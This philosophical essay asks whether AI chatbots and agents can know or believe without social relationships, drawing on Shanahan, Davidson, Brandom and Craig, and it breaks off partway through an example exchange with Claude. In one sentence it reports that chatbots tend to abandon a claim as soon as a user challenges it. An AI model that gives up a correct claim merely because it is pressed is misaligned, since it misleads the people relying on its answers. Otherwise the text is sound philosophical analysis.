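# Can an AI System Without Social Relationships Know or Believe Anything?

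## What it means to ask whether a machine knows or believes something

People say that a chatbot knows the capital of France, or that it believes something false. Philosophers, computer scientists and sociologists disagree about whether such remarks can be literally true. Part of the disagreement is about whether a being must live among others and share a world with them to know or believe anything.

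In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) imagines that Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob replies, "I think it's Burundi." Because Bob is often wrong about such things, Alice puts the same question to BOT, a question-answering program built around a language model, and gets the same answer. She might now reasonably say that Bob and BOT both knew the answer. Does "knew" mean the same thing in both cases?

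People say casually that a phone thinks it is in the car park, which is harmless because nobody takes it seriously. Shanahan accepts Alice's remark on the same terms, as a case of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational believer. The dispute starts when someone says that a machine knows, believes or wants something and means it as more than shorthand. Some researchers would settle the matter with a new term. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that Yildirim and Paul credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions, while their critics reply that such models know nothing in the human sense and that even the limited term misleads. A new term does prevent one confusion,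 but it leaves open whether the word "know" applies as well.

### Belief and knowledge

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be true, whether or not it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk, things most people believe without thinking about them. In this sense, the word does not imply doubt, though it often does in ordinary English. Beliefs typically show in what people do. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside.

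Knowledge requires more than belief, because what is known must also be true. If Burundi lay north of Rwanda, neither Bob nor BOT could have known that it lay south, however confident the answer. Sports fans do say they "knew" the home team would lose when it went on to win, but most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) treat that as exaggeration. True belief is not sufficient either. A man who flips a coin and feels certain, for no reason, that it will land tails does not know it will, even if it does. The textbook analysis, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), therefore has three conditions: a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she has justification for believing it. Nearly all epistemologists now think these conditions are not sufficient, because a justified belief can still be true by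 luck. For example, thirsty travellers might mistake a mirage for water, walk to the spot and happen to find water under a rock.

It is still useful to apply the analysis to Alice's two informants. Both answers are true. Bob's justification looks rather weak, since he is so often wrong. According to one family of theories, process reliabilism, a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, and a good question-answering system might well do better than Bob by that standard. According to rival theories, justification depends only on what is internal to the subject, in some versions only on what she can find by introspection, and it is much less clear what would meet that standard in a program. But belief separates the two cases most sharply, because Bob, however poor his geography, is the sort of being that takes things to be true.

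It is harder to say whether BOT is too. The blog essay *Large Language Epistemology* argues that chatbots probably lack substantial beliefs, because they tend to give up a claim as soon as a user challenges it, where a person would defend it. This is weak evidence, because people also give in under pressure, and how easily an assistant gives in may differ between systems.

Two proposals in the literature loosen the textbook analysis of knowledge, but only one would allow BOT to know something without believing it. Some epistemologists recognise a lightweight sense of "know" that doesn't require justification. For example, a teacher who is asked how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may simply count the students who answer "Vienna". Alice's remark is very close to this. But lightweight knowledge is still true belief, so Alice could be using "knew" in this sense for both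 informants and still be wrong about BOT.

The other proposal challenges the belief condition itself. The philosopher Colin Radford described a quiz-taker, Albert, who correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 but thinks he is guessing. Albert gets most of the other questions right too, which suggests that he learned the facts and retained them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it, and Myers-Schutz and Schwitzgebel later found evidence that many ordinary speakers agree. Critics reply that Albert has a tacit belief, or that he is too unsure to know the date. If Radford is right, proving that BOT has no beliefs would not by itself prove that it has no knowledge. But Albert is an awkward model for a machine because he has many other beliefs, while the worry about BOT is that it has none.

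Knowing or believing something is also different from using the words "know" and "believe" correctly. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, asked fifteen language models of that time questions of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is always yes, but when p was false, the models gave it only 54.4% of the time on average. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. More importantly, the questions test skill with the word "believe", and most people would grant that a toddler who has not yet mastered that word can believe that lunch is coming. Neither a low score nor a perfect one would therefore show whether a system has beliefs.

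### Bare models, assistants and agents

"BOT" is also ambiguous, because "language model" has become a name for several quite different things.

A bare language model is the trained network alone. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. Given the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is", a good model assigns a high probability to "Burundi" and does nothing more. In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) considers it reasonable to say that such a model encodes knowledge, but misleading to say that something completely passive has beliefs. An encyclopedia also encodes knowledge, but we are speaking figuratively if we say "Wikipedia knew it".

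A chat assistant is a language model inside a program that holds conversations. The program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete, then repeats the process for the user's next message. BOT, as Shanahan described it in 2022, also placed a short script before Alice's question without showing it to her. The script introduced a conversation between a human and a clever AI agent and included two sample questions with correct answers, so that the most likely continuation of the text would be an answer. Developers now also train the model further on selected conversations, human feedback and, in some cases, written principles. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the result as a model good at predicting what a particular character, the helpful AI Assistant, might say. *The persona selection model*, by researchers at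 Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, argues that the user is, in an important sense, talking to that character and not to the AI itself.

How an assistant's memory works matters for whether it can have a history with anyone. When a chatbot uses something from an earlier conversation, the app has added the relevant old text to the model's input. The network is the same from one conversation to the next, a point that *PatchLens* (2026), a project on explaining language models to non-experts, includes in its quiz for learners.

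An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The surrounding software, often called a scaffold, gives the model the current state, carries out the action specified in the model's output, and returns the result as new text. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can train other language models, the agents wrote, debugged and ran code and downloaded data from the internet, with a limit of ten hours. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) counts a system as an agent only if it can work with minimal human oversight and pursue high-level goals by breaking them into smaller ones, which in practice requires being able to choose its tools. An agent with the right tools could check a map before answering Alice.

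So asking whether an AI system believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda requires specifying what counts as the system. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) lists several candidates from recent work: the base model, an individual instance (the model together with the preceding text), or the model while it plays a certain persona. When Smolin and Wilder let models reason through a case and estimated a degree of belief from the answers, the estimate changed meaningfully during the reasoning. The network does not change while it runs, so this is some reason to attribute any beliefs there are to the instance. It also means that a conclusion about the bare model, or about the BOT of 2022, does not automatically apply to an agent that can look things up and correct itself.

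### What "social relationship" can mean

Bob has social relationships in at least three senses, and writers on this subject do not always make clear which one they need.

Bob was born into a community of language users and learned words by dealing with them and with the world around them. He is also answerable to others. If Alice doubts him, she can ask how he knows, his peers can argue with him, and there are agreed standards outside his own head for who is right. He also has lasting ties with particular people. After many years together, he knows what interests Alice, what she already knows and what she thinks of him, and he takes all this into account when he replies.

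A castaway who has spent ten years alone on an island has no current relationships and nobody to correct him, but he still knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda if he knew it when he sailed. Current relationships with particular people therefore cannot be a general condition of knowledge, although they may be indispensable for knowing a particular person well. The castaway was still raised in a community, and he is still answerable in a weaker sense, since a passing ship's crew could correct him and he would understand what they were doing. Anyone who wants to make relationships a condition of knowledge has a stronger case if they appeal to learning from a community or to answerability rather than to friendship.

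Learning from a community, being accountable to others and having lasting ties are also separate matters for machines. A chat assistant's model learned from text that communities wrote, without growing up in any of them. Its users often correct it, but it is debatable whether this makes it accountable to them. Whether it has lasting ties depends partly on what information its app stores.

### Three claims of rising strength

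The thought that knowing and believing are bound up with social life can mean any of the following:

- People gave "know" and "believe" their sense by using them of one another (the claim about origins).
- Where there are no relationships, people lack their usual grounds for applying the words (the claim about grounds).
- Only something that stands in social relationships can know or believe (the social requirement).

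Shanahan makes the claim about origins when he calls living, active human beings and other animals the "natural home" of the word "belief". He also makes a version of the claim about grounds. Talk of belief brings expectations that rest on mutual understanding and a common evolutionary heritage, and we share neither with an AI system. He does not assert the social requirement, and he expressly denies arguing that a system based on a language model could never, in principle, merit description in terms of beliefs. Readers have often missed this, and he wrote the 2024 note partly to correct them.

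The claim about origins does not imply the social requirement, because a word can owe its whole meaning to a community and still refer to something that has nothing to do with communities. The word "planet" is an example. People made the word, taught it to their children and argued over its boundaries, and astronomers can redefine it, as they did when they excluded Pluto. But Neptune was a planet before anyone had a word for it, and its being one does not depend on any social relationship.

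This does not refute the social requirement, because the word "spouse" also came from people, and being a spouse, unlike being a planet, consists in standing in a certain relation to another person. The question is whether believing and knowing are more like being a planet or more like being a spouse, and the history of the words cannot settle that. The answer could differ between the two. For example, someone might hold that belief is a condition of the individual and that knowledge is a status others confer.

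The inference from the claim about grounds to the social requirement is also doubtful, though the objection to it is less decisive. A coin that nobody ever checks may still have landed heads, and a machine might likewise have beliefs that we cannot detect because the usual evidence is missing. Shanahan would probably resist the comparison. He asks whether people would still want to say that a machine "believes" things once they understood how it works, without assuming a hidden fact about whether it "really" does. On that approach, missing grounds matter much more.

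The answer depends heavily on whether anyone can supply the missing argument for the social requirement. Without it, many standard theories allow for machines that have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of accounts of belief and desire entail that language agents, systems that store their plans and observations as sentences, can have both.

The philosopher Donald Davidson tried to show that belief depends on social relationships, arguing that a thought gets its object only when two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other. The philosopher Robert Brandom treats believing and knowing as standings in a practice where speakers keep track of what each has committed to and is entitled to claim. The sociologist Harry Collins holds that some knowledge belongs to groups, and that individuals acquire it only by living in them. Interpretationists such as Dennett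 hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. Representationalists instead require the system to have a stored representation that plays the right part in its reasoning and action.

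## The argument that belief needs other speakers and a shared world

The best-known attempts to tie belief to social life start from language. Wittgenstein held in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that people's use of language is part of what they do together and makes sense only within that wider activity. Shanahan starts his 2022 paper from the same point and argues that casual chats, emails and lectures all build on what a child learns by growing up among speakers.

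So far this is a point about language. Someone could accept it and still think that a dog believes there is food in its bowl. According to the introductory notes *Donald Davidson*, Wittgenstein once said that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not that its master will beat it tomorrow. On the usual reading, Davidson went further and argued that a creature without language has no beliefs at all.

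### Davidson's three premises

Davidson published the argument in *Rational Animals* (1982). It has three premises, which Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, quotes in full. In slightly plainer words:

1. Anyone who has any propositional attitude must have many beliefs in the background.
2. Anyone who has a belief must have the concept of belief.
3. Anyone who has the concept of belief must have a language.

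A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is the case. If the argument's premises are true, a creature without language cannot have any propositional attitudes.

A dog chases a squirrel, loses sight of it and barks up the wrong tree. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether the dog believes that the squirrel is in that tree. Davidson thought that a belief about trees requires other beliefs, for example that trees have leaves and roots and do not fly. There is no fixed list, but if a creature had no such beliefs, we would have no reason to say that its belief was about trees. This seems right, but it does not exclude much, because a dog could have its own smaller set of beliefs about trees. Ludwig adds that Davidson's doubts here are about whether our words draw finer distinctions than the dog's thoughts do. These doubts give little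 reason to say that the dog has no thoughts.

Davidson argues that a believer needs the concept of belief. He imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket and then finding none. If he is surprised, he realises that what he believed was false. He must therefore have the idea of a reality that does not depend on what he thinks, which is most of what he means by the concept of belief. He wanted this premise to separate believers from things that merely react, such as a snail that behaves differently in different surroundings. Couto (2022) makes the same point about plants and heat-seeking missiles, whose behaviour we can explain without mentioning reasons. Still, having a false belief seems different from understanding that beliefs can be false. As Couto notes, Davidson conceded that this premise and the next were open to question.

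Davidson had no proof of the third premise and offered an analogy instead. A person bolted to the ground can see which direction an object is in but can't work out how far away it is. Someone who can walk can sight the object from two places and calculate the distance, a method surveyors call triangulation. He thought the idea of an objective world also requires two viewpoints on the same thing, those of two creatures, with language as the baseline that connects them.

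### Two speakers and a table

Davidson later also used triangulation to explain what makes a thought about one thing rather than another. One of his examples is a child learning the word "table".

Suppose a small child says "table" whenever there is a table in front of her. The table is only one link in the long chain of causes that leads her to say the word. The carpenter's work is an earlier link, and the light from the tabletop and the activity in the child's eyes are later ones. All of them are part of the chain every time she says the word. If we consider the child alone, we cannot tell from these causes whether her word is about the table or another link in the chain.

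Now an adult joins her. The adult also responds to tables and can hear the child. When the child says "table" at what seems to the adult the right moment, the adult smiles and repeats the word. The child notices and says it again the next time. Each of them is now responding to the table and to the other's response. If we trace back the causes of each one's response, the two lines meet at the table, so Davidson concludes that the word is about the table. He rules out the activity in the child's eyes because it plays no part in what the adult sees.

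The adult also makes it possible for the child to be mistaken. When the child says "table" in front of a bench, the adult shakes her head. They have responded differently to the same thing, and Davidson thought differences like this give the idea of being wrong its use. He also thought the two must communicate, because each has to be aware of sharing a world with the other. In his view, it would not be enough for two animals to watch each other and the same object.

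James, in *Triangulating Triangulation*, quotes Davidson's comparison of triangulation to teaching a word by pointing. Davidson added that the exchange itself gives the words their content, so the learner does not simply pick up an existing meaning. This is easier to accept about the child learning the word than about the adult teaching it, whose words had meaning before the lesson.

Triangulation is therefore meant both to determine what a thought is about and to give a thinker the idea of error. Ludwig assesses these two roles separately, while Verheggen and Myers combine them into a single argument. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* still raises doubts about the combined argument.

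### Infants and animals

Davidson accepted that a week-old infant is no more a rational creature than a snail is. Older infants and animals much cleverer than snails are harder cases for his view. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), argues that research on both refutes him, whichever sense we give to "the concept of belief".

In a demanding sense, having the concept of belief means understanding that other people can believe something false. In one test of this, psychologists move a toy while another person is out of the room and ask the child where that person will look for it. On the standard view, children do not pass such tests until they are about four. But two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone would deny that they have beliefs. If the standard view is right, the second premise is false. Some researchers think that infants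 pass versions of the test that need no words. If they are right, the third premise is false instead, because those infants have the concept and cannot yet talk.

Davidson's defenders can reply that he meant the concept of belief in a less demanding sense. Couto explains it as a grasp of the contrast between what is the case and what one thinks is the case, and the coin example fits that reading well. Roskies agrees that this is probably what Davidson had in mind, but she argues that creatures without language have this grasp too. In an experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-old infants saw one toy and then another go behind a screen. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. They were apparently surprised, more than a year before they could talk, and monkeys react similarly. Roskies concludes that Davidson's argument looks sound only because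 readers understand the concept of belief in the less demanding sense in the second premise and in a more demanding sense in the third.

The charge of equivocation is a good one, but the evidence from looking times is weaker than Roskies suggests. An infant who looks longer has registered a mismatch, but it does not follow that she has noticed that *she* was wrong. Machines register mismatches too. During the training of a language model, a program repeatedly compares the model's prediction with the word that actually came next, and few people would say that the model thereby grasps the difference between belief and reality. Roskies also mentions work by the psychologist Susan Carey, unpublished at the time, that questions how others have interpreted some of the findings.

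In a related reply on Davidson's behalf, Couto distinguishes correcting behaviour from teaching someone that the behaviour is incorrect. Older vervet monkeys seem to correct young ones, which often give the wrong alarm call, but that does not mean they teach them that the call is incorrect. Davidson compared toilet training a child or a dog with fixing a bathtub so that it will not overflow. This comparison is risky for him because a child's first words also come from training, so he needs to explain how training eventually turns into understanding. Verheggen (2019), in *Donald Davidson*, lists Davidson's own doubts about the continuity between this earlier kind of thought and language among the questions philosophers still debate.

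Couto's main proposal is that Davidson never denied that animals think, and held only that nobody could ever confirm that they do. We may say that a dog believes its owner is home, because this predicts what the dog will do, but we could explain the same behaviour without mentioning beliefs. If that is all Davidson meant, his argument concerns our grounds for using the word "belief" and does not show that belief requires other speakers. This charitable reading is hard to reconcile with his statement that a creature cannot have thoughts unless it interprets the speech of another. It also separates the question of whether a creature has beliefs from the question of whether anyone could confirm them, which he usually treated as one. Roskies explains that philosophers who approach the mind through interpretation see no difference between the beliefs that the best interpretation would ascribe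 to a creature and the beliefs it has. On their view, it is doubtful that a creature could have a belief that nobody could ever confirm.

### A lifelong solitary

The castaway of the previous section is no problem for Davidson, who requires only that a thinker has at some time communicated with someone. A person who has never met anyone is a harder case. Ludwig gives the example of a walker who sees what she takes to be a man on a hillside. She walks towards him for two minutes, looks again and finds a small withered tree. She believes that men do not turn into trees, so she has to give up one of her beliefs, and she decides that there was no man. The example does not depend on whether she has ever met anyone. Ludwig uses it to argue that one person at two different times can supply the two viewpoints that Davidson thought required two people.

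Davidson agreed with Wittgenstein that without a second person there is no basis for calling a reaction wrong. He could say that the walker reacted first one way and then another, and that the later reaction needs something more to count as a correction. He could also object that the story already describes her as thinking about a man and a tree, when the question was how her thoughts could be about anything.

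Ludwig argues, however, that a second person cannot settle what a thought is about, because two people's responses can have many causes in common. Suppose two people watching the television news cry out at the same moment. The picture on the screen caused both cries, but so did the signal, the events in the studio and the events being reported. Similarly, the carpenter's work helped cause both the child's and the adult's responses to the table. We ignore the carpenter because a table strikes us as the natural thing to respond to. If we may rely on what strikes us as natural when there are two people, it is hard to see why we may not do so when there is one, and then we can say that the solitary walker was thinking about a tree.

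Ludwig also asks why a history of communication should matter. When we want to know which concepts someone has, we look at what she can do with them, regardless of how she acquired them. On this view, Davidson could still argue that belief requires language, but he would have to give up the claim that it requires other speakers.

Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, makes the more general complaint that Davidson's writings contain hardly any argument for their starting point. Davidson studies belief by imagining an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language and has to work out both what the speaker means and what he believes. If we start by treating beliefs as things that interpreters ascribe to make sense of people, it is not very surprising that belief turns out to be social.

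None of this proves that someone who had been alone all her life would have beliefs, but Davidson has not proved the opposite either. I would not rely on his argument alone to show that belief requires social relationships.

### Sentences without a shared world

Davidson said less about machines, and in *Rational Animals* he declined to decide whether their origin is the only thing that keeps computers from being rational. He was more definite in a 1990 essay on Alan Turing's test, which a computer passes if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's. According to the introduction to Davidson (2004), *Problems of Rationality*, the essay argues that good answers are evidence that a machine has mastered a language's syntax, but not that it means anything. To find that out, an interpreter would have to see which things in a shared world cause the machine's responses. The machine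 would also need a history of dealing with such things and with people.

Shanahan reaches a similar conclusion about simple chatbots, but says in a footnote that his question differs from Davidson's. Davidson asked whether a creature without language can have beliefs, while Shanahan asks what else must be true of a system that produces sentences before we can take those sentences to express beliefs.

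Shanahan looks for communicative intent, among other things. When Bob tells Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda, he understands that a person asked the question, that she will hear his answer and that it will affect what she believes, and he wants to inform her. According to Shanahan, BOT has no such aim and is not aware that there is anyone to inform.

Bob can also find out whether he is right by looking for himself, consulting a book or a website, asking someone who knows, or debating it with friends. A bare model can do none of this. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it predicts "Neil Armstrong". Given a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, it predicts "the Shire", and given "Twinkle, twinkle", it predicts "little star". We see a fact about the world, a fact about a novel and a line from a nursery rhyme, but the model does the same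 thing each time. Shanahan argues that knowing which words tend to follow which is a different kind of knowledge. One can know that "little" comes after "Twinkle, twinkle", but there is no such thing as knowing *that twinkle twinkle little*.

These examples show that predicting a word differs from knowing a fact, but they leave open whether a network trained to predict words can also come to keep track of facts. Shanahan argues that the network's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth, because the bare model has nothing to check its words against. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a lack of access, since a person locked in a dark room cannot check anything about Burundi either, yet what she learned earlier may still be sensitive to the facts.

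He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether a whole chatbot has beliefs, but his answer for BOT is no. BOT cannot use "true" and "false" in all the ways that people do, he argues, so it "cannot participate fully in the human language game of truth". A language game, in Wittgenstein's sense, is an activity in which words have their use. The game of truth includes making claims, checking them, disputing them and taking them back.

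### From the chatbot to the robot

Shanahan then considers chatbots with added abilities, such as models that take images as well as text. If such a model says that a picture shows a dog, it may be responding to a kennel, since kennels often appear in pictures of dogs. Shanahan would be less worried about a system that formed a guess about an image, checked it, perhaps with a person's help, and adjusted itself to avoid repeating any mistake. Most systems at the time did not do this.

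A system might also consult Wikipedia regularly and update its model to match. Shanahan grants that it then becomes more tempting to speak of the whole system's beliefs. But he thinks looking up Burundi does more than change Alice's expectations about words, because she lives in the world the article describes, among other people who talk about it.

Robots are at the top of the ladder. In a system called SayCan, a user might ask a robot to clear up a spillage. The language model scores how useful possible actions would be, such as finding a sponge. A separate module uses the robot's sensors to score how feasible each action is at that moment, and the robot takes the action with the best combined score. The robot handles real sponges, but its language model learned from text alone, not from talking to people while doing things with them, and the robot uses language for very little.

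In 2022 Shanahan concluded that we should be as cautious about robots of this sort as about systems without bodies. He sounds more relaxed in his 2024 note, where he stresses that the need for caution lessens as systems gain the ability to handle images, then to retrieve web pages and run code, and then to act through a real or virtual body. He illustrates what a simple chatbot lacks with a pot that may or may not be full of water. We can ask a person to go and look and report back, but a simple chatbot can't do this.

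He also explains in the note that "Language models do not literally have beliefs" is shorthand for saying that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for what a model says, even where it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. He dislikes philosophical claims about what something really *is*, and he did not intend his paper to make one. This makes his position easier to defend, because no discovery about a hidden essence of belief could refute it. It also limits how others can use his position, because his advice about words could change as people get used to living with these systems.

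### Contact with the world and contact with people

Shanahan often speaks of a world that we share with other language users. The phrase combines access to a world with the presence of other speakers, but someone can have the first without the second. The walker on the hillside, for example, can check what she sees but has nobody to talk to.

The pot example is mainly about contact with the world. Other people ask the question and hear the answer, but looking inside the pot settles it, and someone alone could do that too. Shanahan's condition that a believer must be able to update its beliefs in the light of evidence does not mention other people either. This part of his case therefore supports a requirement of contact with the world, not a social requirement. By contrast, communicative intent, agreement with other speakers as a test of truth, and learning a language through joint activity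 all require other people.

The AI agents of 2025 and 2026 have much more contact with the world than BOT had. Some of them, like those in PostTrainBench, run the code they write. If a program crashes, the error message changes what the agent does next, even if the agent had said the program would work. This is quite close to the scene with the pot, with a program in place of the water. The contact is narrow, because the agent can reach files and websites but not physical objects, and the results come to the model as text. A web search about Burundi also returns other people's words, not a view of the border. But Shanahan counts books and websites among Bob's ways of finding out. So by Shanahan's standard, it is less misleading to speak of such an agent's beliefs than of BOT's, at least while the agent is working on a task.

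It is less clear how tools affect an agent's contact with people. Suppose a programmer tells an agent that a test fails because of a date format. The agent runs the test and reports that the output points to a different line. The programmer reads the output and agrees. Both have responded to the same thing and to each other, which is roughly Davidson's triangle. Davidson would probably object that the agent has no history of learning words in this way, and Shanahan makes a similar complaint about SayCan. But Shanahan also says in that paper that the nature of the finished model matters more than the process that produced it, though the process matters too. If he is right, and Ludwig is right that having a concept depends on what one can do, then the fact that the agent didn't grow up among speakers is not a strong reason to deny that it has beliefs.

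Communicative intent is harder to judge. In 2022 Shanahan said that BOT did not know there was a person asking, not even in the loose sense in which a phone "thinks" it is in the car park. By 2024 he found it natural to remark that ChatGPT "knows you're a computer scientist", though only as a loose way of speaking, and he has also suggested describing chatbots as playing a role. Tools do little to strengthen the case for communicative intent. A map helps an agent get Burundi right, but it does not give the agent the aim of informing Alice. To have that aim, the agent would have to treat her as someone with beliefs of her own. It might also have to answer to her for what it says, which is where Brandom's account of belief begins.

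## The argument that belief and knowledge are standings among people who answer to one another

Robert Brandom thinks that believing something is a social status, like being married. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he argues that to assert something is to commit oneself to it, and that this commitment exists only because people treat one another as bound by what they say.

### Keeping score

Suppose Bob tells Alice that the last train leaves at ten. She can now hold him to what follows from this, such as that no train leaves at eleven. If he later says he'll catch the eleven o'clock, she can object that he has contradicted himself. She can also ask how he knows about the trains. If nothing supports his claim, he loses his entitlement to it, but he remains committed to it until he takes it back. Each speaker keeps track of what everyone, including herself, is committed to and entitled to claim,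 which Brandom calls scorekeeping. Different speakers may keep different scores.

On this account, understanding a claim means knowing what follows from it, what would be evidence for it and what it rules out. All of this depends on what else one accepts. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* uses an example from Brandom, in which "it's red" is a reason to think that a raspberry is ripe but that a blackberry is not.

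Brandom (1995), in *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, uses this idea to explain why some reliable reporters have no beliefs. A parrot might squawk "that's red" whenever it sees something red, and a thermometer's needle moves when the temperature drops below 70 degrees. Neither can tell what its report would be a reason for. Brandom takes the same view of a twenty-month-old child who says, "The house is on fire." His seven-year-old sister knows that the family should flee and that smoke in the kitchen would be evidence of a fire, but the toddler does not know what he would be making himself responsible for, so he is not claiming anything.

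This is convincing about claims but less so about beliefs, since, as with Davidson's argument, it is hard to deny that toddlers have some.

### What Alice does when she calls someone a knower

Brandom keeps the textbook idea that knowledge is justified true belief, but he applies it to the person who uses the word. When Alice says that Bob knows something, she does three things:

- She attributes a commitment to him, which corresponds to belief.
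- She attributes an entitlement to that commitment, which corresponds to justification.
- She endorses the claim herself, which corresponds to truth.

Suppose Bob stands in a dark room and seems to see a candle ten feet in front of him. Alice knows that there is a mirror five feet in front of him and no candle behind it, but Bob doesn't. She can agree that he believes there is a candle there and that he has good reason to. But she cannot endorse the claim, so she will not say that he knows. According to Brandom, when she does call a belief true, she is committing herself to it, not describing a further property of it. Brandom concludes that knowledge is essentially social, because it involves the difference between the commitments we attribute to others and those we take on ourselves.

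The example assumes that Bob's reasons are just as good in front of a mirror as in front of a candle. A critic can reply that if Bob really sees a candle, he has a reason that someone looking at a reflection lacks, and that this reason guarantees there is a candle. Bob's own standing would then include the truth of what he believes, and we would not need Alice's endorsement to explain what knowledge is. Brandom's conclusion therefore depends on his assumption that good reasons never rule out error.

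Brandom accepts that people can be entitled to claims they cannot defend. If Bob reliably spots candles in dark rooms, he may know that there is one in front of him even if he can't say why anyone should trust him. But when Alice calls him reliable, she relies on the inference that if Bob, in a dark room, comes to believe there is a candle, there probably is one. She is treating his commitment as a reason for her own, and Brandom thinks that she, unlike Bob, must be able to cite his reliability.

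### Bob and BOT

Alice can easily attribute a commitment to Bob. He said that he thought Burundi was south of Rwanda. He would agree that someone who drives south out of Rwanda could end up there, and he would take his answer back if she showed him a map with Uganda south of Rwanda instead. Alice can also endorse his claim once she has looked at a map herself. His entitlement is doubtful, because he is so often wrong about such things that she cannot reason from "Bob says so" to "it is probably true". She needs something else in his favour, for example that he once lived near the border.

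With BOT, Alice endorses the same claim, and she may have better grounds for trusting the answer if BOT has the better record. But a good thermometer supports the same kind of inference, and Brandom does not count thermometers as knowers. An entitlement must be to some commitment, and on his account BOT has made none. He gives the same answer to those who think knowledge requires only true belief and a reliable process. He thinks they are largely right about justification but wrong about belief.

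We might deny that BOT has made a commitment for either of two reasons, both of which apply to a parrot: it cannot infer one claim from another, and it cannot take responsibility for a claim. But a machine can have one of these failings without the other. If Alice asks a current assistant what follows from Burundi's being south of Rwanda, or what would count against it, she will usually get sensible answers. If understanding is the practical ability to tell what is a reason for what, it is hard to maintain that such a system has none. The better reason to deny that it has made a commitment is that it isn't bound by its answer as Bob is by his.

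### Derived beliefs

Brandom allows people to say that a dog believes there is food in its bowl, but in *Making It Explicit* he treats the beliefs of creatures without language as derived from the practice of those who interpret them. We explain what the dog does by attributing reasons to it, and we know what reasons are from our own practice of giving and asking for them. In 1995 Brandom marked such states with an asterisk. An animal can have beliefs*, and it has knowledge* when these are correct and come from a reliable process. It shares only reliable responses with real knowers, as the parrot does with a person who reports red things.

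The same treatment can apply to machines. Alice may say that BOT believes* that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and even that it knows* this. Her remark would be correct in a derived sense, but its content would depend on people like her. If every interpreter disappeared, BOT could go on producing the same answers, but it would no longer have even derived beliefs. To have beliefs of its own, it would have to become an interpreter and keep score on others.

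That is an odd result for animals, since dogs were finding food long before anyone interpreted them. Brandom can say that the dog's informational states were there all along and that only their description in terms of reasons depends on us. But then those states already explain why the dog goes to the bowl, which is much of what we want beliefs to explain. Someone who thinks a belief is whatever carries information and guides behaviour can therefore say, without qualification, that the dog has beliefs.

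### Good informants

Edward Craig reaches a social account of knowledge differently, by asking in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) what people need the word "know" for. People depend on one another for information. For example, someone on the ground who wonders whether a tiger is coming should ask a friend in a tree. A community therefore needs a way to mark whom to ask, and Craig suggests that people use "know" for this. On his account, the concept of a knower starts as the concept of a good informant, someone who is likely enough to be right about the question, whom the inquirer can recognise as such, and who can tell her the answer.

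People also recommend informants to others, whose needs may differ from their own. Craig argues that the concept of knowledge therefore gradually stopped depending on any one inquirer's situation. We now say that a spy knows things he will never tell and a castaway knows things nobody will ask him.

Craig distinguishes an informant from a mere source of information. A visitor who arrives dripping wet is a source of information about the weather, as a tree's rings are about its age, but a visitor who tells his host it is raining is an informant. He can see what she wants to find out, and he may mention something useful that she did not think to ask about.

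BOT answers Alice in words, but so could an encyclopedia, which is only a source. A current assistant is more like an informant. If Alice asks it for the road to Burundi, it might add that the border is closed. If it adds this to help her, it is cooperating, but that again raises the unsettled question of whether it has communicative intent. Craig's account also suggests a reason to say that machines "know" things. If the word exists to mark whom to ask, people who regularly ask machines will want to use it for the good ones.

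For Craig, the social element in "know" lies mainly with the inquirers who use the word, because their shared need gives it its purpose, rather than with the person they describe. In that respect "know" is more like "planet" than like "spouse", which applies only to someone in a social relationship. Informants do have to cooperate, which is a social condition, but the spy example shows that someone can know something without cooperating.

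In Brandom's account, endorsement is Alice's own act and requires nothing of Bob. She also draws the inference herself when she grants him entitlement because he is reliable. Only the commitment requires Bob himself to take part in the practice. Brandom's case that a knower must take part in social practice therefore depends on his account of belief. Without that account, calling something a knower could still be a social act, but the description could be true of a machine with no social life.

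### A chatbot under questioning

Muhammad applied Brandom's standard to a short exchange with Claude Sonnet in November 2025. Muhammad first asked for 150 to 200 words on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and read the answer as a set of commitments: that adults should be free to choose their relationships, that AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort", that they also carry real risks, such as dependency, and that governments should therefore regulate these products, not ban them.

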